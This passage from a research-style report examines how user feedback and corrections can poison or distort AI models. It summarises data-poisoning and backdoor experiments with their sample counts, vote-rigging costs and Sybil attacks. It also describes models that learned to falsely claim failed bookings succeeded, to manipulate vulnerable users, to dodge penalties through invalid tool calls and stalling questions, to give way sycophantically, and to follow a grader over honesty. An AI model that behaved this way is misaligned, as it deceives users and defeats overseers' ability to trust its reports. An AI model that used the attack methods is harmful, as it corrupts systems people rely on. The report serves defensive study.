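People also abuse feedback for reasons other than money. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the score of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. Bursztein also found people on black-market forums discussing how to use Google's reporting systems against a competitor, and lists revenge and covering one's tracks among the other motives.

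Activists also try to corrupt AI systems as a protest. In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that tries to feed damaged training data to AI companies' web crawlers. According to a source quoted in the original coverage, its members work for major US AI companies. A Reddit group called r/poisonai, also founded in January, had 46,000 followers by August. Its members invent stories in the hope that AI models will absorb them. The reasoning, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026), is that less reliable models might discourage companies from scraping creative work or building ever larger systems.

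The group's biggest success so far came when DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the summary tool as badly combining material from several web sources. That is a search failure and doesn't show that anyone changed a model's weights. Reddit took no action and told AdNews that the group is clearly satire. TechRadar also notes that AI companies filter and review their data, which makes commercial models much harder to poison than a web page.

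Corrections may also be politically motivated. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found government-linked propaganda in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to train models.

None of these cases shows fake corrections changing the behaviour of a released chatbot. The activists mostly target web pages rather than feedback buttons, so their actions are evidence that the motive exists, but not that people are acting on it through corrections. Nearly all the cases involve fakes, probably more because fakes get noticed than because they are common. News stories rarely cover large numbers of people who are honestly wrong, or a company that reports only the errors that hurt its sales.

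### How few ratings can implant a claim

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what one ordinary user could do with a feedback button. The simulated attacker can write prompts and rate replies but can't write the replies or edit the training data. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false claim, then rates those replies highly. Ratings differ from corrections but enter training in much the same way.

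The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, and KTO, a training method that learns from thumbs-style ratings. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,800 came from a public collection of preferences and 200 (10%) were poisoned examples from the attacker. One target was a fictional animal. The team asked the model to choose between a statement that described the animal as real and one that said no such species exists. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on which of two versions of the attack was used. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

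In another experiment, the attacker promoted false financial news, and the model's rate of choosing the false headlines rose from 34% to 80.7%. The team then varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary data and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. The effect was already statistically significant with 100 poisoned examples, and it was still 73% when 10,000 ordinary examples diluted them a hundredfold.

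If every example has the same weight, the attacker's influence share in that diluted case is about 1%. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is enough because the poisoned examples all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones cover other subjects and don't counteract them. A developer who looks only at each user's share of all the data could therefore miss someone who supplies nearly all the data on one subject.

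The results are much weaker when the model has to write its own answer:

| What the attacker promoted | Training | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional animal | KTO, 200 of 2,000 poisoned | 51% or 65% (5% before) | Model kept to its original answers |
| Fictional animal | DPO, 200 of 2,000 poisoned | 11% | 5% |
| False financial news | KTO, 200 of 2,000 poisoned | 80.7% (34% before) | Model kept to its original answers |
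| False claims, larger test | KTO, 5,000 of 10,000 poisoned | Not reported | 16% |
| Insecure code | KTO, 200 of 2,000 poisoned | 53% | 60% |

For false facts, the last column matters more because people usually ask chatbots open questions. When the team trained the model on 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them poisoned, the model still fell back on what it had learned before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim, and no company is likely to let one person supply half of its feedback.

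DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, also weakened the attack. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51%. The paper shows that the attack works with more than one training method, but not that the methods are equally vulnerable.

The team considers the 34% starting rate for false news a reason to think the results are conservative, since the attack had to improve on a noisy baseline. But the rate also means that the model had no firm knowledge of the subject to begin with, and a better-informed model might be harder to mislead. The team got GPT-5 to produce the false text in about 43% of attempts, but did not train it on the results and could not test the filters and other safeguards that commercial developers may use. The experiments therefore show that an unprotected pipeline for a small model is vulnerable, but not how far this applies to a large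 commercial one.

Insecure code is the exception, at 60% of open-ended answers. The attacker promoted a common bad habit that skips a security check, and the team explains the result by saying that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to override something it knows. If that is right, a model's values may be vulnerable too. A model already refuses some requests and complies with others, and already both agrees and disagrees with users, so an attacker could try to shift that balance without teaching it anything new. Hillel and colleagues did not test this.

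A correction can also give an attacker more control than a rating does. In a comparison experiment, the attacker put chosen answers directly into the training set, again as 200 of 2,000 examples. The model then picked the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. A pipeline that uses users' own text as the preferred answer without review comes close to giving every user this access.

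These numbers apply to honest mistakes too. The training examples contain no record of motive, so 200 people who sincerely believe in the same non-existent animal would have the same effect as one attacker who submits 200 fake corrections. The attacker has the advantage of choosing the subject and wording, but a popular misconception can easily lead to more than 200 corrections without anyone organising them.

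### Does the number needed grow with the data?

Larger datasets would be harder to poison if an attacker had to corrupt a fixed share of the data. At 0.1%, for example, the attacker would need 10 bad records in a set of 10,000 but 10,000 in a set of 10 million.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that scale offers much less protection than this. They studied backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to make the models write gibberish after the trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,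 and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its data.

Corrections normally enter during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training. The researchers also tested this stage by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, and the result was similar for GPT-3.5-turbo.

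The 250-document result does not establish how many fake corrections would break any given chatbot. The attacker in these experiments writes the training text directly, and Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits its claim about the 250 documents to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Backdoors are also easier to plant in one respect, because clean data almost never contains the trigger and so does not teach the model otherwise. Accurate texts about Amundsen, by contrast, would counteract a false date for him, and a larger dataset contains more of them. The near-constant count is therefore more worrying for obscure subjects than for well-known ones. Further training on clean data also weakened one of the backdoors in the study, though slowly and unevenly.

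Giving corrections extra weight could reduce the number an attacker needs. A correction with a weight of 20 counts like 20 copies, so 13 of them might have the same effect as 250 ordinary poisoned records. This estimate is rough because 20 copies of one text probably teach a model less than 20 different texts, and neither Souly and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues varied the weights. Still, it is fairly clear that extra weight helps the attacker, and developers who privilege corrections should take that risk into account.

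### When the false correction is the reference answer

Bad corrections can have lasting effects without changing a model's weights. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied SkillOpt, a system that improves a model's instruction file while leaving the model itself fixed. The system runs the model on a batch of tasks and scores the results against reference answers. It then has a model propose edits to the file, and keeps a new version if it scores higher on a separate set of validation tasks. The attacker could contribute only tasks and their reference answers. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which is far more capable than the models in the other two studies.

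One test used a training set of 400 short trivia-style questions. Of these, 30% contained a marker and had the same false reference answer. In all three runs, the system wrote itself a rule linking the marker to that answer. With the finished file, the model gave the false answer to all 200 test questions with the marker and to none of 200 without it. In the one run with a direct comparison, the model answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly with the poisoned file and 171 with a clean one, so normal testing would not have revealed the problem.

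The attack failed in a second test, where the model edited spreadsheets and the false references called for an extra entry in one cell. A quarter of the 80 training tasks were poisoned. None of the three runs kept an exact rule, and the model never made the extra entry in the 120 test tasks that contained the marker.

Koh and colleagues traced the failure to two features of the system. The model that proposes edits is instructed to write general advice and leave out task-specific values, so it detected the pattern but omitted the details. When the researchers relaxed that instruction, exact rules formed, but in two of the three runs a limit on the number of edits per step kept them out. Nobody designed either feature as a defence, and the first could also block legitimate corrections that depend on an exact value. The two tests also used different settings, so the comparison doesn't show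 that spreadsheets are safer than trivia.

This study's results don't support a simple threshold. In one run with 50 training questions, 5 false references were enough, while in another with 200 questions, 20 were not. The outcome depended partly on whether the edit containing the rule happened to arrive with useful ones. In a separate check, adding the rule to the starting file left its average validation score unchanged, and this version passed the test 3 times out of 10. When the rule was bundled with a helpful edit, the file passed 10 times out of 10, because the system accepts or rejects all the changes together. Testing each edit separately might catch this, but the study did not include such a test.

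False answers in the validation set also helped the poisoning succeed. With 100 training questions, 10 of them poisoned, the system wrote the false rule but never adopted it as long as the validation answers were clean. When 5, 10 or 20 of the 100 validation answers were also false, it adopted the rule each time. These were single runs, so they don't give reliable odds, but they show that bad feedback can both change a system and help that change pass validation.

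The damage was at least easy to repair. When the researchers deleted the rule from one of the finished files, the model stopped giving the false answer and still got 174 of 200 ordinary questions right, the same number as before.

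## What a model learns when corrections count against it

Giving extra weight to corrections can do harm even if every user is honest. Training makes a model more likely to behave in ways that score well, so if a correction lowers the score of the answer that prompted it, training favours any behaviour that leads to fewer corrections. That includes giving better answers, but it also includes feedback gaming, in which a model learns to get good feedback or avoid bad feedback without doing the task better.

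### A simple model of the incentive

Let *w* be the weight of a correction, *p* the chance that an answer contains an error, and *q* the chance that the user notices the error and reports it. The expected penalty for each answer is then

$$w \times p \times q$$

With *w* = 1, *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. It falls to 0.05 if the model makes half as many errors, or if it makes just as many but users report only half as many of them, so training on the penalty alone rewards both changes equally.

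Raising *w* therefore rewards hiding errors as well as avoiding them. Suppose vaguer answers make errors half as easy to spot, but lower the model's reward elsewhere by 0.3 points because users find them less helpful. At *w* = 1, vagueness reduces the penalty for corrections by only 0.05, so total reward falls. At *w* = 20, it reduces the penalty by a full point, so total reward rises. A higher weight also increases the reward for real improvement, but almost any model can be vague, even one that lacks the knowledge to make fewer errors.

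Hiding errors also reduces the model's incentive to avoid them. If *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, avoiding an error lowers the expected penalty by only a fifth as much.

Users object to right answers too, so the formula needs another term. If *f* is the chance that a user objects to an answer that is right, the expected penalty becomes

$$w\,[\,p\,q + (1-p)\,f\,]$$

In the example, *f* = 0.05 raises the penalty from 0.1 to 0.14, and a model that made no errors would still have a penalty of 0.05. On some subjects *f* is probably higher than *q*. Someone who believes astronauts can see the Great Wall from the Moon will object to the right answer and accept the wrong one, so the model scores better by repeating the myth.

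A model penalised for being corrected can lower the penalty by concealing errors, avoiding tasks that might draw a correction, or giving way to users who are wrong. It doesn't have to plan this, because training will reinforce any of these behaviours that occasionally occurs by chance and scores well. This applies most directly when users' reactions feed straight into the reward. If a reviewer checks each correction first, the model gains nothing by giving way to a false one, but errors that nobody reports still go unpenalised.

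### Concealing errors

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, and the team trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

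In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a table or a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when it mentioned the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had gone through. It told one user it had booked an anniversary dinner at a rooftop restaurant, although the error message included an instruction not to give false information. At other times it tried to talk users out of their plans, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

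A variant of the formula explains why lying paid. Say that admitting a failure costs the model *d*, while concealing it costs *w* if the user finds out. Honesty pays only if

$$d < w \times q$$

In the booking setting, *d* was large because users disliked hearing about the error, and *q* was close to zero because they couldn't see it themselves. Real customers would find out when they reached the restaurant, but by then their ratings might already be in the training data. A higher *w* doesn't help if users also file corrections about failures that the model admits, because *d* then rises with *w*. Raising *q* would help more, for instance by comparing what the chatbot tells users with the booking tool's own records.

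Williams and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot would single out vulnerable users. Users described temptations such as going back to heroin, and the vulnerable ones gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The chatbot also received notes that hinted at whether each user was gullible or independent-minded. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. The team then gave the trained chatbot the same message twice, from a man who had shouted at his staff and snapped at his wife. When the notes described him as independent-minded, the chatbot offered to help him explore the causes of his stress. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and incompetent.

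This kind of harm doesn't show up in average scores. On public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model that had learned to target the 2% scored about the same as the original.

The team tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but even when it made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour hardly fell. The model scored better on the public tests, so it looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from booking at all. It told a film fan worried about subtitles that reading them for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer, which a judge model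 can easily mistake for friendly advice.

These experiments show that feedback gaming can emerge quickly, but not how common it is. The team chose settings where they expected trouble and designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. The 2% result also depended on notes that revealed who was vulnerable, although many chatbots now keep memories that could serve the same purpose.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a milder version of the problem without rewarding harm directly. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would appeal to simulated audiences, and told the models to stay truthful. Most measures of bad behaviour rose, some from a low level. Misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to between 1.3% and 1.4%, depending on the training method. The other model's social media posts, however,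 became more accurate.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions. One description in each pair came from a model that misrepresented products 2.6% of the time after training, up from 2.3% before. People preferred the trained model's description in 56% of 925 comparisons. A shopper who sees only the description cannot detect a false claim in it, so *q* is again close to zero.

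A penalty can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts rather than stop taking them. If training penalises only the shortcuts a model mentions, the model can avoid the penalty by taking the same shortcuts without mentioning them.

### Avoiding tasks that might draw a correction

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is an example from a released product. Cursor can retrain it on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that in a trial with Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

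These are useful gains for a product with so many users, but a model that successfully gamed feedback would also receive fewer dissatisfied messages. The surviving edits are better evidence of improvement, because programmers tend to remove code that doesn't work. But a model that attempted only safe edits might do well on that measure too.

Composer learned to avoid risky work. It calls software tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

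The other exploit was subtler. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer faced no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions can be useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. Its editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

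Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users creates more opportunities for such tricks, but they argue that a model will find it harder to get away with them. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted trick in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

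The argument amounts to the claim that *q* is high. This is plausible for code, since programmers object often, but much less plausible for general conversation, where most failures draw no complaint. Cursor's account supports the claim only partly, because the company caught the excess questions by watching the edit rate and doesn't mention user complaints. The question in dispute is still whether the reward captures what users want.

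A developer can discourage avoidance by making it costly. Suppose a model loses *b* points whenever it declines a task or stalls. Ignoring any reward for success, it does better to attempt the task only if

$$p < \frac{b}{w \times q}$$

With *b* = 0.1, *w* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the model should attempt anything it has at most a 20% chance of getting wrong. If the developer raises *w* to 20 and keeps *b* the same, the limit drops to 1%. A developer who gives corrections more weight should therefore also penalise needless refusals and questions more heavily.

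Needless refusals are often hard to identify. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 14 models replied when a simulated user challenged their answers. After challenges to health advice, 57% of replies deferred to an outside authority, often by telling the user to see a doctor. The figure was 49% for legal advice and 6% for questions of fact. Much of this deference is probably sensible, and the study doesn't link it to training on complaints. But few people would correct a referral to a doctor, so a reward based on corrections would encourage referrals whether or not the user needed one.

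### Giving way to wrong objections

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, including backing down when they wrongly object. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A new signal can weaken the main one even if nobody reduces the main one directly. For example, if the main signal supplies 60% of the reward and a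 new one increases the total by a quarter, the main signal's share drops to 48%.

Before release, automated evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but there was no test for sycophancy, and the company sided with the users. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. The users' approval was weak evidence, since ratings like theirs had helped to train the model. OpenAI didn't publish separate results for each change, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

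#### How often models give way

Models differ widely in how they respond to objections. In tests by Alnasser and colleagues, models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim 0.8% of the time, compared with 40% for an old DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. Apologies were a poor sign that a model had changed its position, since 59% of the replies containing one still kept the original claim.

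A model should change its answer if the answer was wrong, so the rate at which models change answers after an objection doesn't measure sycophancy by itself. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) replayed the same conversations with and without an objection on eleven commercial models, to account for answers that would have changed anyway. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to polite objections by redoing the calculation, and at least 84% of its reworked replies reached the right conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work. When the user stated an opposing view, Haiku abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

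The type of objection mattered as well. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. For Haiku 4.5, doubt had the larger effect (22 points, against 13 for an opinion). Claude Opus 5 didn't move in either case.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for whether objections do more good than harm. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the share of wrong answers that the model repairs after an objection, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. Accuracy then changes by

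$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

and the objection helps if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). Lee tested four small models on multiple-choice questions, challenging every answer without giving a reason. Qwen3-4B got 66% right at first. With room to write about a page before it settled on a final answer, it repaired 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, for a gain of 5.7 points. When Lee limited it to a few sentences, it repaired only 12.3%, and its accuracy slipped by about a point. Some of what looks like sycophancy may therefore come from tests that don't let a model think.

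At the higher repair rate, the break-even accuracy is 76%. A model that abandoned right answers and repaired wrong ones at the same rates, but started out right 90% of the time, would lose about 8 points if users challenged everything it said. More accurate models may have different rates, though. On an easier set of questions, where Qwen3-4B started at 86%, it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and its accuracy still rose.

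The evidence is mixed on whether challenging a model helps it fix wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models give up right answers to short factual questions but didn't help them fix wrong ones. One possible reason is that a model can rethink a problem but can't work out a fact it never learned.

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that small models followed the user 14 to 50 percentage points more often when an objection named a specific answer than when it didn't. So the corrections most useful for training, those that include the answer, are also the ones a model is most likely to accept when they are false. The result also makes it hard to compare sycophancy scores from differently worded tests.

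To reduce sycophancy without making a model stubborn, a developer has to reward it for correcting wrong answers and for standing by right ones. That requires knowing which answers were right, and a user's objection alone isn't enough to determine that.

#### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human preferences, which would make user feedback a prime suspect. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by testing three open models at each stage of training. The table shows how often each model gave up a right answer under rebuttal:

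| Model | After pretraining on general text | After training on example answers | After preference tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

On this measure, preference tuning made two of the three models less sycophantic. The team also tested whether models echoed users' opinions or too readily validated people who asked for advice. Preference tuning increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

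*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached a different conclusion about one of the same models, finding that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference tuning. The studies used different tests, so both could be right. On the test of echoed opinions, for example, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of about 80% before preference tuning, so it could not have doubled.

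The second study also suggests how preference tuning can spread sycophancy even when the training data seem neutral. Developers sometimes build preference pairs by taking preferred answers from one model and rejected answers from another. The more sycophantic the first model was compared with the second, the more sycophantic the newly trained model became.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) offers a partial way to reconcile these results. The study tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of development. In most lines, the tendency to give way was present after pretraining, and later training could raise or lower it. But later training largely determined which questions a model gave way on. For Tülu 3 8B, the pattern after preference tuning predicted the released version's pattern well, while the pattern of a sister model built from the same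 pretrained base predicted it poorly.

A developer who stopped using user feedback would therefore still have a sycophantic model. But feedback can make sycophancy worse, as it probably did with GPT-4o, and may shift it to particular subjects. None of these studies varied the weight of real users' corrections, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### When a model aims at the grader

The behaviours described so far can arise even if the model has no information about how its developer scores it. A model that has this information might go further and behave well only where it expects good behaviour to earn a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, and it answered 4 when a stray note in the input indicated that a grader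 would reward even numbers.

Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a reward-seeking model and a trustworthy one act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore made the two conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The first copy should be less honest if the model follows the grader, and the second should be less honest if it follows only the leadership.

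They applied this method to early and late versions from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish its task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
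|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions followed the grader, but the gap grew from 16 to 78 points. In tests of coding style, where neither option was better, the tendency to follow the grader also grew on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks.

The grader in these documents was an automated program, and the team tested unreleased versions, so the results don't show that any public model treats users' corrections this way. A developer could use the same method to find out, by training two copies of a model on opposite accounts of whether corrections lower its reward and comparing how openly the copies admit mistakes.

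If a model responded to corrections like this, it would be careful with people who seemed likely to catch its errors and careless with everyone else. The chatbot that targeted gullible users already behaved somewhat like that. Weighting corrections more heavily wouldn't solve the problem, because it raises the penalty only for errors that someone reports. Checking conversations where nobody complained would help, provided the model couldn't predict which ones the developer would check.

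## Provenance: who made the correction and what prompted it

A developer who checks conversations without complaints will find errors that nobody reported, but still has to decide which complaints to trust. Provenance is the record of who made a correction, in what circumstances, and what happened to it before training. For the Amundsen correction, it might include a code for the user's account, the conversation so far, the model version that answered 1912, and any changes that software or reviewers made to the user's message. With such a record, a developer can try to answer five questions:

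| Question | What a developer can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | Whether a program is acting with nobody behind it | Whether the person is sincere |
| Is the person independent of the others? | Whether fifty corrections are fifty separate reports | Whether all fifty people share a mistake |
| What is their record? | How often their earlier corrections were right | Whether this one is right |
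| Did they supply the content they then rated? | Whether the rating is evidence about the content at all | Whether the content is true |
| Has the correction changed on its way to training? | Whether the model trains on what the user said | Whether the user was right |

A developer can answer all five questions and still train on a false correction, so it's better to check the correction against a source where one exists. Provenance matters most for complaints about length, tone or bias, which can't be checked this way.

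### One person with many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one person uses many accounts to be counted as many people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard this is to prevent in peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files for one another. Keeping copies on several machines is safe only if the machines have different owners. Without a trusted agency to confirm that they do, a computer can either test newcomers itself or accept those that others vouch for.

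A test has to demand something scarce, such as the computing power to solve a puzzle. But an attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of identities. Vouching fails too, because if three vouchers are enough to admit a newcomer, three colluding participants can admit as many fakes as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

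An AI company controls its own accounts, but it usually doesn't know who its users are. It relies on phone companies, email providers and banks to limit how many accounts one person can open. Douceur warned that systems with this kind of hidden dependence can become insecure when something changes outside them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives examples: attackers can easily get several phone numbers or email addresses, and virtual cards have weakened credit card checks.

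CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out programs, have also lost much of their value. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that by 2010 people were solving them for as little as a dollar per thousand. One program now passes every challenge in a well-known version, in no more attempts than a person needs.

Some services trust older accounts more. This slows down an impulsive prankster, but fifty accounts age as quickly as one, and an attacker in a hurry can buy old ones. It also silences newcomers, including the specialist who opens an account and spots an error in their own field on the first day. (Wikipedia restricts new accounts too, but combines this with other checks, as the next section describes.)

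Charging for accounts raises the attacker's costs more reliably. But a company that wants more favorable answers about its kettles can treat the fee as a marketing expense. Many honest users can't afford the fee or won't pay to report somebody else's mistake, so the model would learn mostly from people with money to spend.

### What it costs to rig votes

Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many fake votes it would take to change the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website that compares AI models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to score each model, with essentially the same formula that developers use to train reward models. Both teams simulated their attacks on about 1.7 million past votes and did not attack the live site. Chatbot Arena said at the time that it knew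 of no real attempts.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes an attack in two steps. The attacker first works out which model wrote each answer. A simple program that compared word counts could do this with over 95% accuracy for most models, given well-chosen prompts. The attacker then votes for (or against) the target model whenever it appears. Because the site picks models at random, the attacker has to submit many prompts for each useful vote:

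| Change in the target's rank | Rigged votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. The two exceptions were moves of the third-placed model, which had received far more votes than the others. Honest votes gave some protection here because they were about the model the attacker was trying to move.

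In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can raise a model's ranking by voting on matchups between other models, because the site calculates all the scores together. With 20,000 new votes, an attacker who used every vote to promote the target model raised it by about 10 places, compared with 4 for one who voted only when it appeared. In some cases a few hundred votes were enough to improve a ranking.

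*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* also gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here *N* is the number of actions the attacker needs, *m* is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of each action, and the one-off cost of building the program that recognises models. With no defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for that program.

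Requiring a login raises the cost of each account, and limiting votes per account means the attacker needs more accounts. Puzzles raise the cost of each action. A rule against reusing prompts would cost the attacker the most, because they would have to train a new recogniser for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. Training would cost almost $40,000 for a move that takes 18,000 prompts. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and more puzzles. Logins may also change how honest people use the site once they no longer feel anonymous, according to the study.

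Detecting suspicious accounts worked less well. The same study compared each account's votes with those of ordinary users. This caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but not those who followed the public ranking. The site could catch the second group too by publishing a slightly scrambled ranking, but ordinary users would then see a less accurate ranking.

Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts for repeating the same vote removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack. A more careful attacker made about 20% of their votes look normal. This cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. Discarding votes that contradicted past results still left the target six or seven places higher. That filter would be especially harmful for corrections, because a true correction of a popular misconception also contradicts most of the earlier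 data.

An attacker who targets a company's feedback system knows which company's model they are using, so unlike an attacker on Chatbot Arena, they don't need a recogniser or thousands of wasted prompts. If they need 250 corrections and the developer accepts five per account, they must get 50 accounts, which would cost $100 at $2 each or $2,500 at $50 each. But if the developer gives corrections a weight of 20, about 13 may be enough, by the rough estimate given earlier, and the attacker needs only three accounts. Extra weight can therefore cancel out much of the protection that expensive accounts provide.

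### Proving personhood without giving a name

A personhood credential lets its holder prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential. They also require that each website see a different pseudonym for that person, and that neither the websites nor the issuer be able to link these pseudonyms, even if they cooperate. An AI company could use these credentials to limit how many corrections each person submits, and to ban someone who submits fakes, without learning anybody's name.

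Porcelli describes a related system based on the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by December 2026. The user's wallet first shows an issuer that the user holds a state identity. The user's browser then creates random numbers, disguises them and sends them to the issuer, which signs them without seeing the original numbers. The browser removes the disguise and keeps the signed numbers as tokens, so it can use a different one at each website. The website can check the signature, but even the issuer can't tell whose token it was.

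Two tokens from the same person look unrelated, so a developer couldn't build up a record of that person's corrections. It would be more useful to give each person a lasting pseudonym on each website, as Adler and colleagues propose. The limit on tokens also doesn't fully work yet, because the current design lets wallet users delete a pseudonym and create another, so one person can collect several batches of tokens.

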